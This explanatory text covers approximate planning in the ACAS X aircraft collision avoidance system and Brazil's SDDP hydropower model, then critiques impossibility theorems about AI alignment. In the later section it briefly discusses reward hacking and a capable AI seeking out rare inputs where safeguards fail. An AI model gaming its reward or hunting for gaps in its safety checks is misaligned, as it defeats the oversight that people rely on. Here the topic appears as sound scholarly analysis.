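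## Two systems in daily use: aircraft collision avoidance and hydropower planning

Aviation engineers and electricity operators use approximate planning methods where a mistake can bring down an aircraft or leave a country short of power. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory designed ACAS X, a successor to the collision avoidance system that airliners carry today, by solving a simplified MDP in advance. To decide how much water to keep in its reservoirs, Brazil's grid operator samples possible rainfall and improves its plan in repeated passes.

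### From rules to a table

At least 25,000 aircraft carry the current system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. TCAS acts in the last minute or so before a possible collision. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, and if the aircraft would pass too close, it tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off. To choose the instruction, TCAS assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds. It first picks the direction that gives more separation, then the mildest instruction that gives enough.

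*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both pilots comply. Its rules work less well when people behave unexpectedly. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew received a TCAS instruction to climb while the air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller, the other crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. A later version of TCAS handles this situation better, but each new rule can have effects in other situations that are hard to predict.

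ACAS X replaces most of the rules with a table of numbers. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, describes an encounter with five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the last instruction given, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. For each combination, the table gives the expected cost of every instruction. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 possible instructions, plus "clear of conflict", which means the pilot doesn't need to do anything.

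The designers made the problem small enough to solve by leaving out most of the horizontal geometry. They replaced range, bearing and speed with a single variable, the time until horizontal separation is lost. This works because ACAS Xa gives only vertical instructions, which hardly affect horizontal motion. Adding three more variables with 20 values each would make the table 8,000 times larger.

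The other variables are continuous, so the designers divided them into a grid. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, say that an adequate model may need as many as 10 million states. The model gives the aircraft random accelerations and the pilot a random delay in responding. It assigns a large penalty to a near-collision and small penalties to issuing an alert, strengthening an instruction or reversing its direction.

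A computer then fills in the table with the usual backward calculation for MDPs, starting from the moment of possible collision. For the 2012 prototype, this took about 10 minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB. Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that the model allows more trajectories than there are particles in the universe, and that the backward calculation accounts for all of them without listing any. A finer grid would be more accurate, but doubling the number of values for each of the four continuous variables would make the table 16 times larger.

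Some of the results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude and there is still time, the best action is often to wait. Random movements will soon put one aircraft above the other, and an early instruction might send the pilot the wrong way.

### Weighting the table by the belief

The table is computed as if the aircraft's exact state were known, but the sensors are noisy. In flight, ACAS X therefore represents its belief about the state as a small set of weighted states. Once a second, it looks up the value of each instruction in each of these states, interpolating between grid points, and gives the instruction with the best weighted average. Katz and colleagues call this method QMDP.

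Suppose the belief gives a 60% chance that the intruder will pass above and a 40% chance that it will pass below. The values here are invented, and higher is better.

| Instruction | If the intruder passes above | If it passes below | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | −1 | −20 | −8.6 |
| Climb | −20 | −1 | −12.4 |
| None for now | −5 | −5 | −5 |

ACAS X waits. A second later it has a new measurement and repeats the calculation.

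The shortcut is in the last row. The backward calculation valued waiting as if the agent would always know the exact state, so the −5 holds only if all doubt is gone by the next second. QMDP therefore overestimates the value of waiting and assigns no value to the information an action would provide.

In the earlier example with two value hypotheses, this can stop the agent from ever asking which one is true. Asking is worth 6. Suppose the agent can also wait a step without penalty, learns nothing by waiting, and has no deadline. QMDP assumes that the truth will be known after the wait, so it values waiting at 7, the average for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. The agent therefore waits, faces the same choice with the same belief, and waits again.

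Collision avoidance suits the method much better. New measurements arrive every second whichever instruction the pilot receives, so choosing a different instruction would provide little extra information. The method's assumption would be harder to defend for a system that had to choose between flying and taking measurements.

ACAS X also simplifies encounters with several intruders by computing the value of each instruction against each intruder separately. It then chooses the instruction whose lowest value is highest. Robust planning uses the same worst-case rule, but takes the minimum over models instead of intruders.

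When two aircraft both have a collision avoidance system, each has its own sensors, so together they face a decision problem of the kind that Bernstein and colleagues proved NEXP-complete. The designers let the aircraft with the lower identification number choose first, which avoids a search for the best joint policy. That aircraft sends the other a message such as "do not climb", and the other chooses from the remaining options. Katz and colleagues accept that this is worse than ideal coordination, but it takes less computation and communication, and it works with the TCAS units already in service.

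### Tests against TCAS

Lincoln Laboratory tested the new logic by replaying radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters. The recordings contain too few near-collisions to measure risk, so the team also generated artificial encounters from a statistical model of US airspace. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the prototype reduced collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS.

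The measure of risk is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near-collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, which is 46% lower. The article also gives the improvement in safety as 54%, but that is the share of the TCAS risk that remained.

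The change in alerts depended on the type of encounter.

| Normal procedure | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pass 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| Aircraft pass 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |

ACAS X did worse on approaches to parallel runways because its model left them out, so the system treated an aircraft approaching the next runway as a threat. More computation would not have helped, because the table was already optimal for an airspace without such approaches. The designers later added an optional mode for them, called ACAS Xo.

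The radar recordings probably understate slightly how often ACAS X alerts, because they cover only encounters in which TCAS gave an alert and leave out any in which only ACAS X would have. The artificial encounters don't have this problem, but they depend on how well the airspace model represents pilots. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that safety can suffer if pilots don't respond as the optimisation assumed, and they extend the model to cover uncertain responses.

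Flight tests check the simulations. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters, then had airline pilots use the system across the United States for nine months. Tests of this size are too small to measure a collision rate, but Katz and colleagues say the airline trial led to changes in the traffic alerts and in the tracking of other aircraft.

The designers also had to decide what to optimise, and nobody could say in advance how many needless alerts were worth accepting to avoid one near-collision. The team set penalties for such outcomes, computed a table, examined its behaviour with experts and changed the penalties or the logic, in a tuning process that took 15 months. The table is optimal for penalties that people adjusted until they liked the results. The designers therefore settled most of their uncertainty about value on the ground, and the aircraft doesn't have to resolve any of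 it in flight.

### Checking the table by proof

Simulation tests only a sample of encounters, so it can miss a bad entry in a table of millions. One remedy is to search for failures deliberately, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) did by using reinforcement learning on ACAS X prototypes to look for the most likely sequences of events that end in a near-collision.

Formal verification is meant to cover every case. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out the positions from which each instruction keeps the aircraft apart, assuming that the pilot follows it and the intruder flies in a straight line. They proved the result with theorem-proving software and compared it with a version of ACAS X then in development. In some positions the system's advice conflicted with the theorem. Each conflict gives the designers a specific table entry to examine, but it doesn't mean that a collision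 is likely, because the table minimises average cost, which can mean leaving a small risk to avoid many alerts. The 2021 paper on collision avoidance games extends the proofs to intruders that make their own decisions.

Researchers have also compressed the tables into neural networks, which need less memory. This made ACAS X one of the first test cases for software that proves properties of neural networks. One such property is that the network always gives an instruction to climb when both aircraft are in level flight and the intruder is below. These proofs also depend on assumptions, and most of the proofs assume that the pilot follows the instruction.

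### Approval and adoption

The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an equipment standard for it in 2020. Maggard (2023) says in the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* that nobody had yet applied for certification, although the agency had stopped taking new TCAS II applications in March 2022.

European Union (2025) rules allow large aeroplanes to carry either the latest version of TCAS II or ACAS Xa from March 2025. FlightGlobal reports that airlines won't have to install the new system. A month after the rules took effect, EUROCONTROL said it was unclear when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe or manufacturers would supply the equipment. The International Federation of Airworthiness says ACAS Xa is already in use and is replacing TCAS II as airlines renew their avionics. Even if that is right,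 nearly all the operating experience so far is with TCAS.

Pressure to switch from TCAS to ACAS X grew after a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., in January 2025. TCAS worked as designed, but it doesn't give pilots instructions at low altitude. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and that operators retrofit existing ones. AIN (2026) reports that operators face a requirement to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions, and possibly ACAS X as well.

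### Brazil's reservoirs

Brazil gets more than half of its electricity from hydropower. Each month the grid operator decides how much water to release and how much fuel to burn in thermal plants. Water is free, but water released now won't be available in a drought next year. The official planning model, NEWAVE, covers five years in monthly steps, with extra years added so that its plans don't end the five years with empty reservoirs.

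A table like that of ACAS X is impossible for hydropower planning, because ten reservoirs with 100 possible levels each have 10²⁰ combinations, even before counting recent rainfall, which helps predict the next month's. In 1991, Mario Pereira and Leontina Pinto published a method that doesn't need such a table, called stochastic dual dynamic programming (SDDP). It relies on each extra unit of stored water being worth no more than the one before. If the costs and limits are also linear, a few straight lines or flat surfaces can approximate the future cost of every possible storage level.

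Suppose there is one reservoir, with 12 units of water, and the country needs 10 units of energy in each of two months. A thermal plant can supply up to 5 units a month at a cost of 1 each, and every unit of unmet demand costs 5. Rain will add either 2 or 9 units before the second month, with equal probability. SDDP works as follows:

1. For each future month, the planner draws a finite list of possible inflows. Here the list is 2 and 9. From now on it solves the problem defined by these lists.
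2. In the forward pass, it draws a sequence of inflows and makes each month's decision in turn, minimising the immediate cost plus its current estimate of the future cost. The estimate starts at 0, so the planner burns no fuel in the first month and stores 2 units.
3. In the backward pass, it starts from the last month and returns to the storage levels it has just visited. With 2 units stored, a dry second month costs 10 (5 for fuel and 5 for one unit of unmet demand) and a wet one costs nothing, so the average is 5. One more stored unit would save 5 in the dry month, or 2.5 on average. If x is the amount stored, this gives the line 5 − 2.5(x − 2), called a cut.
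4. It adds the cut to its estimate of the future cost and begins another forward pass.

Each extra unit of water saves less than the one before, so a cut equals the true future cost at the reservoir level visited and is never above it at other levels. An estimate built from cuts is therefore never too high, and the total cost it predicts from the first month is a lower bound on the cost of the best policy. The average cost of following the current policy is an upper bound, because the best policy can't cost more.

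| Round | Water stored | Lower bound | Average cost of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

After three rounds, the two bounds meet, so storing 3 units is optimal. The planner evaluated only the storage levels it visited, rather than every level on a grid.

### How far to trust the bounds

The planner can calculate the policy's average cost exactly when there are two inflows, but 100 possible inflows in each of 59 future months give 10¹¹⁸ sequences, so it has to estimate the average from a sample. The backward pass stays manageable because it doesn't go through whole sequences. With 20 inflows a month and 200 visited levels, it solves about 236,000 small linear programs in each round.

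The upper bound then has a margin of error, which affects when to stop. Pereira and Pinto stopped when the lower bound fell within the confidence interval around the estimated cost. Alexander Shapiro objected in 2011 that a smaller sample gives a wider interval and so lets the planner stop sooner. Suppose the lower bound is 100 and the estimated cost is 110, give or take 12. Under the original rule, the planner would stop here, although the policy could cost 22% more than the best one. Shapiro proposed comparing the lower bound with the top of the interval instead.

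Even when the bounds meet, the policy is optimal only for the inflows on the lists. Its estimated cost also tends to be too low because of the optimizer's curse, and a model fitted to past rainfall may miss a lasting change in climate.

The number of rounds can also grow very quickly with the number of reservoirs. Brazil's planners have dealt with this partly by pooling many reservoirs into a few large ones measured in units of energy. That keeps the calculation small, but the pooled model may include transfers of water between plants that real rivers don't allow.

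### Adding CVaR

A policy that minimises average cost can accept a serious shortage if the shortage is unlikely enough. Brazil had a severe one in 2001, when the government told consumers to cut their electricity use by about a fifth. The authorities first responded by setting minimum storage levels and ordering thermal plants to run more than the planning model recommended. In 2013 they added risk aversion to the model itself by having it minimise a weighted mix of the average cost and CVaR, the average cost over the most expensive cases.

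The two-month example shows the effect if the dry month has a probability of 10% instead of 50%.

| Water stored | Average cost | Cost if dry | Unmet demand if dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 0 |

A planner that minimizes only the average cost stores 2 units and allows the shortage. If it puts more than one ninth of the weight on the worst 10% of cases, it stores 3 units, which raises the average cost by half and eliminates the shortage.

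Shapiro and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off when they applied SDDP with CVaR to a model of the Brazilian system in 2013. The average cost rose, while the cost of the worst scenarios fell. In such a model the highest costs come mostly from unmet demand, so a lower cost in those scenarios largely reflects less severe shortages. The simulations can help planners decide how much extra average cost to accept in return, but that decision is a value judgement.

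The official settings have changed several times. In 2013 the model put a weight of 25% on the worst half of cases. Since January 2025 it has put 40% on the worst 15%. A case in the worst group counted for 1.25 times its probability under the 2013 settings (0.75 + 0.25/0.5) and now counts for about 3.3 times (0.6 + 0.4/0.15). Also in January 2025, the operator adopted a hybrid version of NEWAVE, which represents hydropower plants individually in the first part of the horizon, where decisions are most immediate, and pools them later.

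CVaR weakens one of SDDP's advantages, a simple check on how far the policy is from optimal. The model applies CVaR month by month, so each month's cost includes the risk-weighted cost of the next, and so on to the end. Averaging the cost of simulated sequences no longer gives an upper bound on this nested objective. The lower bound remains, but planners need more elaborate methods for the check.

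### What field records leave out

The backward calculation for ACAS X is exact only for a grid model whose state is always known. In flight, the system chooses by weighting the possible states by their probability, and those choices may not be the best possible. Within the model, the designers could bound the shortfall by comparing the policy's simulated penalty with the penalty in the table, which assumes perfect sensors. SDDP computes a similar gap as it runs, at least when it minimises average cost. Neither calculation accounts for errors in the model of pilots or rainfall, so experience in use would be especially valuable.

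That experience accumulates slowly for collisions. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet airliners at about one in 650 million flight hours, and the world's fleet flies about 75 million hours a year, which implies about one collision every nine years. Confirming that a new system had halved the rate would take many decades of flying. Alerts are common enough to study directly, and monitoring of TCAS has shown that most US alerts occur during normal and safe operations. But when a pilot climbs in response to an alert and the aircraft miss each other, nobody observes what would have happened without the instruction. The NTSB (2026) therefore had to use simulation after the Washington accident to find out whether a helicopter version of ACAS X would have helped. In the simulation, the system reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than 50%.

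Hydropower planners can test a policy that nobody has used by replaying past inflows, because rainfall doesn't depend on how much water the operator releases. Collision avoidance is harder to test this way because pilots react to instructions. Brazil's inflow records, which start in 1931, cover less than a hundred years and include only a handful of severe droughts. The replay also has to assume how demand and fuel prices would have behaved.

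Outcomes in the real system don't show the effect of the model's policy alone either. During the drought of 2021, the authorities again ordered thermal plants to run beyond the model's schedule. The country avoided rationing, but the reservoir levels that year resulted from the model, the orders and the rain that eventually came.

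## Design advice drawn from impossibility results

The designers of ACAS X and NEWAVE simplified their problems until a computer could handle them. Some researchers instead prove that an ideal cannot be achieved, then advise designers on what to do about it. Even a correct proof can fail to support the advice, because it may cover only contrived cases or rest on an assumption that a designer can drop.

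### Agreement between people and machines

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as reaching agreement. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective scores every possible state of the world from 0 to 1. The agents have different information, and they exchange messages about the scores they expect. They agree if, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

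For example, suppose Alice knows whether a visitor has a nut allergy, and a robot knows whether a cake contains nuts. Each assigns a probability of 0.5 to the fact they don't know. The score is 1 if the cake is safe to serve and 0 if it isn't. In fact the visitor is allergic and the cake contains nuts. Alice expects a score of 0.5 and reports it. The robot works out that the visitor must be allergic, because otherwise Alice would have reported 1. It therefore reports 0, and Alice comes to expect 0 too.

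This works so quickly because Alice and the robot start with the same prior. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, cites a result by Scott Aaronson that two agents with a shared prior need at most about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. Nayebi does not assume a shared prior, since people and AI systems may begin with very different expectations.

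The main theorem is a lower bound. For some objectives and priors, any method of reaching agreement has to exchange on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable and advises designers to settle on a short list of objectives.

The formula gives modest numbers unless the list is enormous. The bound below is for ten agents and ε = 0.01, and omits a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify.

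| Objectives | Bits | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,600 | 830 bytes |
| 1,000 | 660,000 | 83 kilobytes |
| 1 million | 660 million | 83 megabytes |
| 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 93 petabytes |

The bound is linear in M, the number of objectives, so it grows exponentially only if M does. Nayebi points out that this happens if there are about as many objectives as states, and 50 yes-or-no facts define about 10¹⁵ states. But the theorem doesn't show that human values involve that many objectives. The number of objectives can also be much smaller than the number of possible value systems. Twenty independent yes-or-no questions produce about a million value hypotheses, but the agents have to agree on only 20 answers. Similarly, AssistanceZero made predictions about separate blocks instead of whole houses.

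The theorem also says only that hard cases exist. If a thousand objectives always give the same scores, agreement on one settles them all.

### The gap between the bounds

Nayebi also describes a protocol that always reaches agreement. The agents exchange messages until some single prior could account for all their current beliefs, adopt that prior, and then continue as in Aaronson's method. This takes at most on the order of

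M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

messages, where D is the number of states. For one objective, two agents, 50 yes-or-no facts and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁵ messages. The general lower bound for the same case is about 13 bits. The theorems leave open where a typical objective falls between these figures.

For a narrower class of protocols, Nayebi proves a lower bound that also grows with D, which closes most of the gap. In these protocols, the agents construct a common prior in a particular way, and no single bit may change the relative likelihood of two states by more than a fixed factor. Nayebi considers this realistic because people and machines usually change their minds gradually. But the conversation about the cake breaks this rule, because Alice's report ruled out two of the four states. The bound does not apply to a designer who can arrange such messages.

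Agents with limited computing power can't calculate their expectations exactly, so in Nayebi's protocol they estimate one another's beliefs by sampling. The time bound then grows exponentially with the number of states. Even for two agents with a shared prior, one objective and a very loose standard of ε = δ = 1/2, Nayebi's formula gives a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. Aaronson's formula, which assumes unlimited computing power, gives about eight messages for the same standard.

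Much of that figure comes from an extra requirement that an outside observer should have trouble telling the agents from perfect Bayesians. Without this requirement, the formula still gives an absurdly large number, with about 35,000 digits. However, both figures are upper bounds on the time one protocol takes, and they don't rule out a much faster protocol.

### The needle in the haystack

Nayebi proves one lower bound for agents that sample. Suppose the robot gives some state a probability of one in a million and Alice considers it impossible. A protocol that learns about beliefs only by drawing samples needs on the order of a million samples to detect the difference. In the extreme version, the difference shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially.

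Nayebi infers from this that "reward hacking is globally inevitable". Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The sampling result shows that samples can miss rare states. For reward hacking to follow, the score must also be wrong in one of the missed states, and the system must be able to reach that state and gain by doing so. These conditions may often hold for powerful optimisers, but the theorem doesn't establish them.

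The example is also less alarming under Nayebi's definition of agreement. If Alice and the robot have no private information, their expected scores can differ by at most one in a million, so they already agree for any ordinary ε. The rare state matters only if it is extremely bad. If a disaster is a million times worse than an ordinary mistake, the mistake takes up only a millionth of a scale from 0 to 1 that includes the disaster, and ε has to be smaller than that for the mistake to count.

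Nayebi advises aiming oversight at the cases that matter most for safety, for instance by searching for failures deliberately and setting separate error limits for different parts of the state space. This advice is sound, and the same reasoning supports importance sampling and the stress tests of ACAS X, but a designer can't work out from the theorem which cases matter most.

The advice to keep the list of objectives short has less support from the lower bound. Cutting a thousand objectives to ten reduces the bound from 83 kilobytes to 830 bytes, a difference few designers would notice. A better reason for a short list is that people have limited time, and someone who needs a minute to think about each objective will spend almost 17 hours on a thousand. But the agents have no guarantee about any objective they drop, and the theorem doesn't measure the possible loss. Nayebi leaves open which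 small set of objectives would be enough for safety, and points to follow-up work on corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

Agreement is also different from safety. Nayebi's criterion treats people and machines alike, so people who adopt a machine's mistaken view satisfy it. Conversely, a machine that always asks before acting could be safe even if it disagrees with its users about many things.

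### Morality as a planning problem

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) asks how much computation a machine would need to follow the main moral theories exactly. The analysis of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their outcomes, begins with an agent that can consult an oracle. The oracle instantly gives the value of any plan, so the agent only has to choose a plan, without predicting its outcomes.

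To find the best single action out of n, the agent asks n questions. If it can combine actions, it must also ask about the combinations, because two actions that are good separately may be bad together, and the result may depend on their order.

| Available actions | Plans of one or two actions, in order | Plans of any length, order ignored | Plans of any length, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
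| 10 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Stenseke introduces the idea with a salad bar, where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple are each delicious but awful together. Someone who could judge a billion salads a second would need 13 days to find the best one with 50 ingredients, and about 37 years with 60. The preprint gives 37 billion years for 60, but this must be a mistake, because ten more ingredients multiply the time by only 1,024. The argument still holds, since 100 ingredients would take about 40 trillion years.

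The agent has to check every plan because the oracle may give any plan any value, so knowing the values of a million plans doesn't help predict the value of the next one. Settling for a nearly optimal plan doesn't help in the extreme case where one plan is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, because the agent still has to find that one plan to get anything.

Real choices usually have more structure. If the values of actions added up, the agent could ask 60 questions, one for each of 60 actions, and take every action with a positive value. Suppose instead that the 60 actions fall into 12 groups of five, and that actions affect each other's value only within a group. The agent can then find the best combination in each group with 31 questions, or 372 in total. As with the structural conditions for POMDPs, the designer needs evidence that the world has this pattern.

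Stenseke draws on known hardness results for causal inference, planning with hidden states, logic and learning to conclude that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This follows if "perfect" means finding the exact answer to every possible problem of these kinds. Stenseke concentrates on exact answers because moral theories, read strictly, demand the best option, and because anyone who accepts an approximation has to decide how close is close enough. But Stenseke also acknowledges that small problems are manageable and that some hard ones have good approximations, and therefore advises building the best machine that limited resources allow. Engineers would have to do that even if every planning problem were easy, because no machine has perfect information.

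Under the Moral Tractability Thesis, a further proposal directed at moral philosophers, a moral theory meant to guide action should require only computations that the agent can carry out. A theory that fails this test may need revision.

### Standards and decision procedures

Consequentialists have a reply that predates this literature. In 1971 R. Eugene Bales argued that utilitarianism can explain what makes an action right without telling anyone how to decide what to do. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick also offered their principle as a standard, not as a strict decision procedure.

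Peter Railton developed the distinction in 1984. He describes a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he doesn't play his best. The player would win more if he thought about the game instead, though winning is still the measure of his success. Similarly, Railton argues, a person may do more good by acting from affection or habit than by calculating consequences.

Expected value, V(π), can be the right measure of a policy even if no machine can find the policy that maximises it. A hardness theorem counts against maximising expected value as a planning procedure, but it doesn't show that some other standard for judging policies is correct.

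Sampling can estimate the value of a given policy even when the best policy cannot be computed exactly, so a designer can still compare a few candidate policies by their expected value. The best candidate might be a simple rule that doesn't calculate expected value. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality uses expected value this way, to choose among programs.

The reply is limited because these estimates depend on the simulator being right. If the expected value is infinite or undefined, as in de Blanc's theorem, the standard fails along with the procedure. A consequentialist then has to change the theory, for example by bounding utility.

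Assigning blame is also difficult. A machine may follow the best procedure anyone could have given it and still, in one case, produce a worse outcome than another action would have. If we judge each action by its actual results, that action was wrong, although nobody could have designed the machine better. Stenseke worries that we can't tell a moral failing from a lack of competence without a clear account of how standards relate to procedures. Railton accepts that someone with the best possible character will sometimes act wrongly. For a machine, it is natural to look for fault by asking how its designers chose the procedure and whether they could have found a better one with reasonable effort.

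### Objectives that no ranking can satisfy

Some impossibility results have nothing to do with computing power. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from theorems in population ethics, which studies how to compare populations of different sizes. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several of them. One leads to a circle, which is easiest to see with numbers:

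1. Take 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 each. Raising them to 101 and adding a million people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are still worth living, doesn't make things worse.
2. Giving all of these people a welfare of 2 is at least as good, because it removes the inequality and raises the average.
3. Giving all of them a welfare of 3 is better still.
4. But the original 1,000 people have excellent lives, and that is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, including a million or so with a welfare of 3.

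Together these steps make the original population better than itself. Each step looks reasonable, but no complete ranking of populations can respect them all.

Eckersley concludes that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should be able to treat some comparisons between outcomes as uncertain, rather than use an objective function that ranks every pair. He proves that when the comparisons would otherwise form a circle, such as A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, at least two of them must be uncertain. If only one were uncertain, the others would together determine its answer.

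The conclusion depends on keeping all the conditions. Some philosophers prefer to give one up, for example by accepting that a large enough population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it.

An agent with an uncertain objective still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, and admits that none of these is ideal. Maximising the average of several possible utility functions would not avoid the impossibility result, because the average also ranks every pair of populations and so must break at least one of the conditions. Eckersley's advice therefore helps only if the agent responds to uncertain comparisons in some other way, such as by asking a person.

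### Checking that a system is safe

In the preprint *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) goes much further and claims that safe, highly capable AI is impossible in principle. Yao assumes that a capable system can implement any yes-or-no function of m input bits, that verification must cover every possible input, that more errors never mean less risk, and that society tolerates fewer errors as systems become more powerful.

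The most solid theorem concerns verifying that a policy is always safe. Given a logical formula, Yao constructs a policy that behaves safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true, so the policy is always safe only if the formula is always true. Deciding whether a policy is always safe is complete for coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. So unless P = NP, no fast method can decide this for every policy.

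Yao says that the result also holds when society allows a small error rate, such as one in a billion. But the proof covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits, and that is less than the share of a single input. At one in a billion, the proof therefore covers at most 29 input bits. With 29 bits there are only 537 million inputs, which a computer testing a billion a second would finish in about half a second.

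With more input bits, an error rate of one in a billion allows some failures, and random testing can check whether a system stays below that rate. If 3 billion random inputs produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that it does. Yao objects that a capable system will seek out the rare inputs on which safeguards fail, so results for random inputs are misleading. This is a serious objection to random testing, and it has the same source as the optimizer's curse. But it is also an objection to measuring safety by error rate, and the theorem is about error rates.

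Yao also claims that safe policies have "measure zero", which means that a randomly chosen policy has no chance of being safe. The proof fails because it measures each network's safety by a margin that changes continuously with the network's parameters. A network whose margin is above the required level therefore stays safe after any small enough change, so if one such network exists, the safe set has a positive volume. Yao also sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372%) met a safety threshold. Such policies were rare in the sample, but this result can't support a claim that their share is zero.

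Yao offers developers three options: limit what AI systems can do, accept a risk that nobody can rule out, or invent designs that are safe by construction. This choice doesn't follow from the verification theorem, which concerns a method that would work for every policy. A developer has to check only the system they have built, and can design it to be easy to check. Researchers have proved useful properties of particular neural networks for collision avoidance, even though checking arbitrary networks is intractable.

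### What a proof assumes about the data

In the abstract of *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that using machine learning to create a system that thinks like a person is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They want researchers to stop treating today's AI systems as models of the mind and to use AI as a set of tools for building theories of cognition.

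The theorem is more qualified than the abstract. According to the Dutch language-studies site Neerlandistiek (2024), which reported on a talk by van Rooij, the theorem is that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models", even if the model only has to be approximately right.

Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), points out that the original paper's abstract and introduction discuss examples of situations and the behaviour that goes with them, but its proof lets the examples come from any distribution that a fast program can sample from. Human behaviour may be much easier to learn than the worst such distribution.

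Some of these distributions are impossible to learn quickly. For example, each situation could be a random number, and the matching behaviour could be one digit of that number after encryption with a secret key. A fast program can produce any number of examples, but if the cipher is secure, no fast learner can predict the next digit better than by guessing. People mostly don't behave like this. Language models predict human writing far better than chance, so at least human writing has patterns that a machine can learn, though this doesn't show that a machine can learn everything about how people think.

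Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that anyone who expects learning to succeed should say which feature of human behaviour makes it possible. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij made a similar demand of scientists who say that the brain approximates Bayesian inference. The demand is reasonable, but failing to meet it doesn't prove that learning is intractable. To prove that, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour contains patterns as hard as those in the proof, which requires evidence about people as well as mathematics. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody has proved that machines will reach human-level intelligence, and argues only that this kind of proof can't show that they won't.

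### Four questions for an impossibility result

Before acting on an impossibility result, a designer can ask which instances are hard, what the proof assumes, whether it rules out approximate as well as exact solutions, and which of its assumptions the designer can change.

| Result | Hard instances and key assumption | Does it rule out approximate solutions? | What a designer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
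| Nayebi, messages needed for agreement | Some choices of objectives and priors | Yes, below the stated number of bits | The number of objectives, or the need for full agreement |
| Nayebi, samples needed | Beliefs that differ only about a very rare state | Not if a small average error is acceptable | How the agents choose their samples |
| Stenseke, best plan | Any plan may have any value | Yes, if values really are arbitrary | Which combinations of actions the machine considers |
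| Eckersley, ranking populations | A complete ranking that keeps every condition | Not a question of accuracy | Whether the objective ranks every pair of outcomes |
| Yao, verifying safety | Policies that encode logical formulas | Only for error rates below 2⁻ᵐ | The design of the system, and the error rate allowed |
| Van Rooij and colleagues, learning cognition | Examples from any distribution that a fast program can sample | Yes | The task and the data, but not how people behave |

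The last question often matters most in practice. The designers of ACAS X, for example, let one aircraft choose first, which avoided the NEXP-complete problem of planning jointly for two.

Changing an assumption can also introduce errors. ACAS X did worse than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways because its model left out such approaches. A designer who avoids an impossibility result by changing the problem therefore needs to check, with data not used in the design, that the new problem still resembles the one the system will face.
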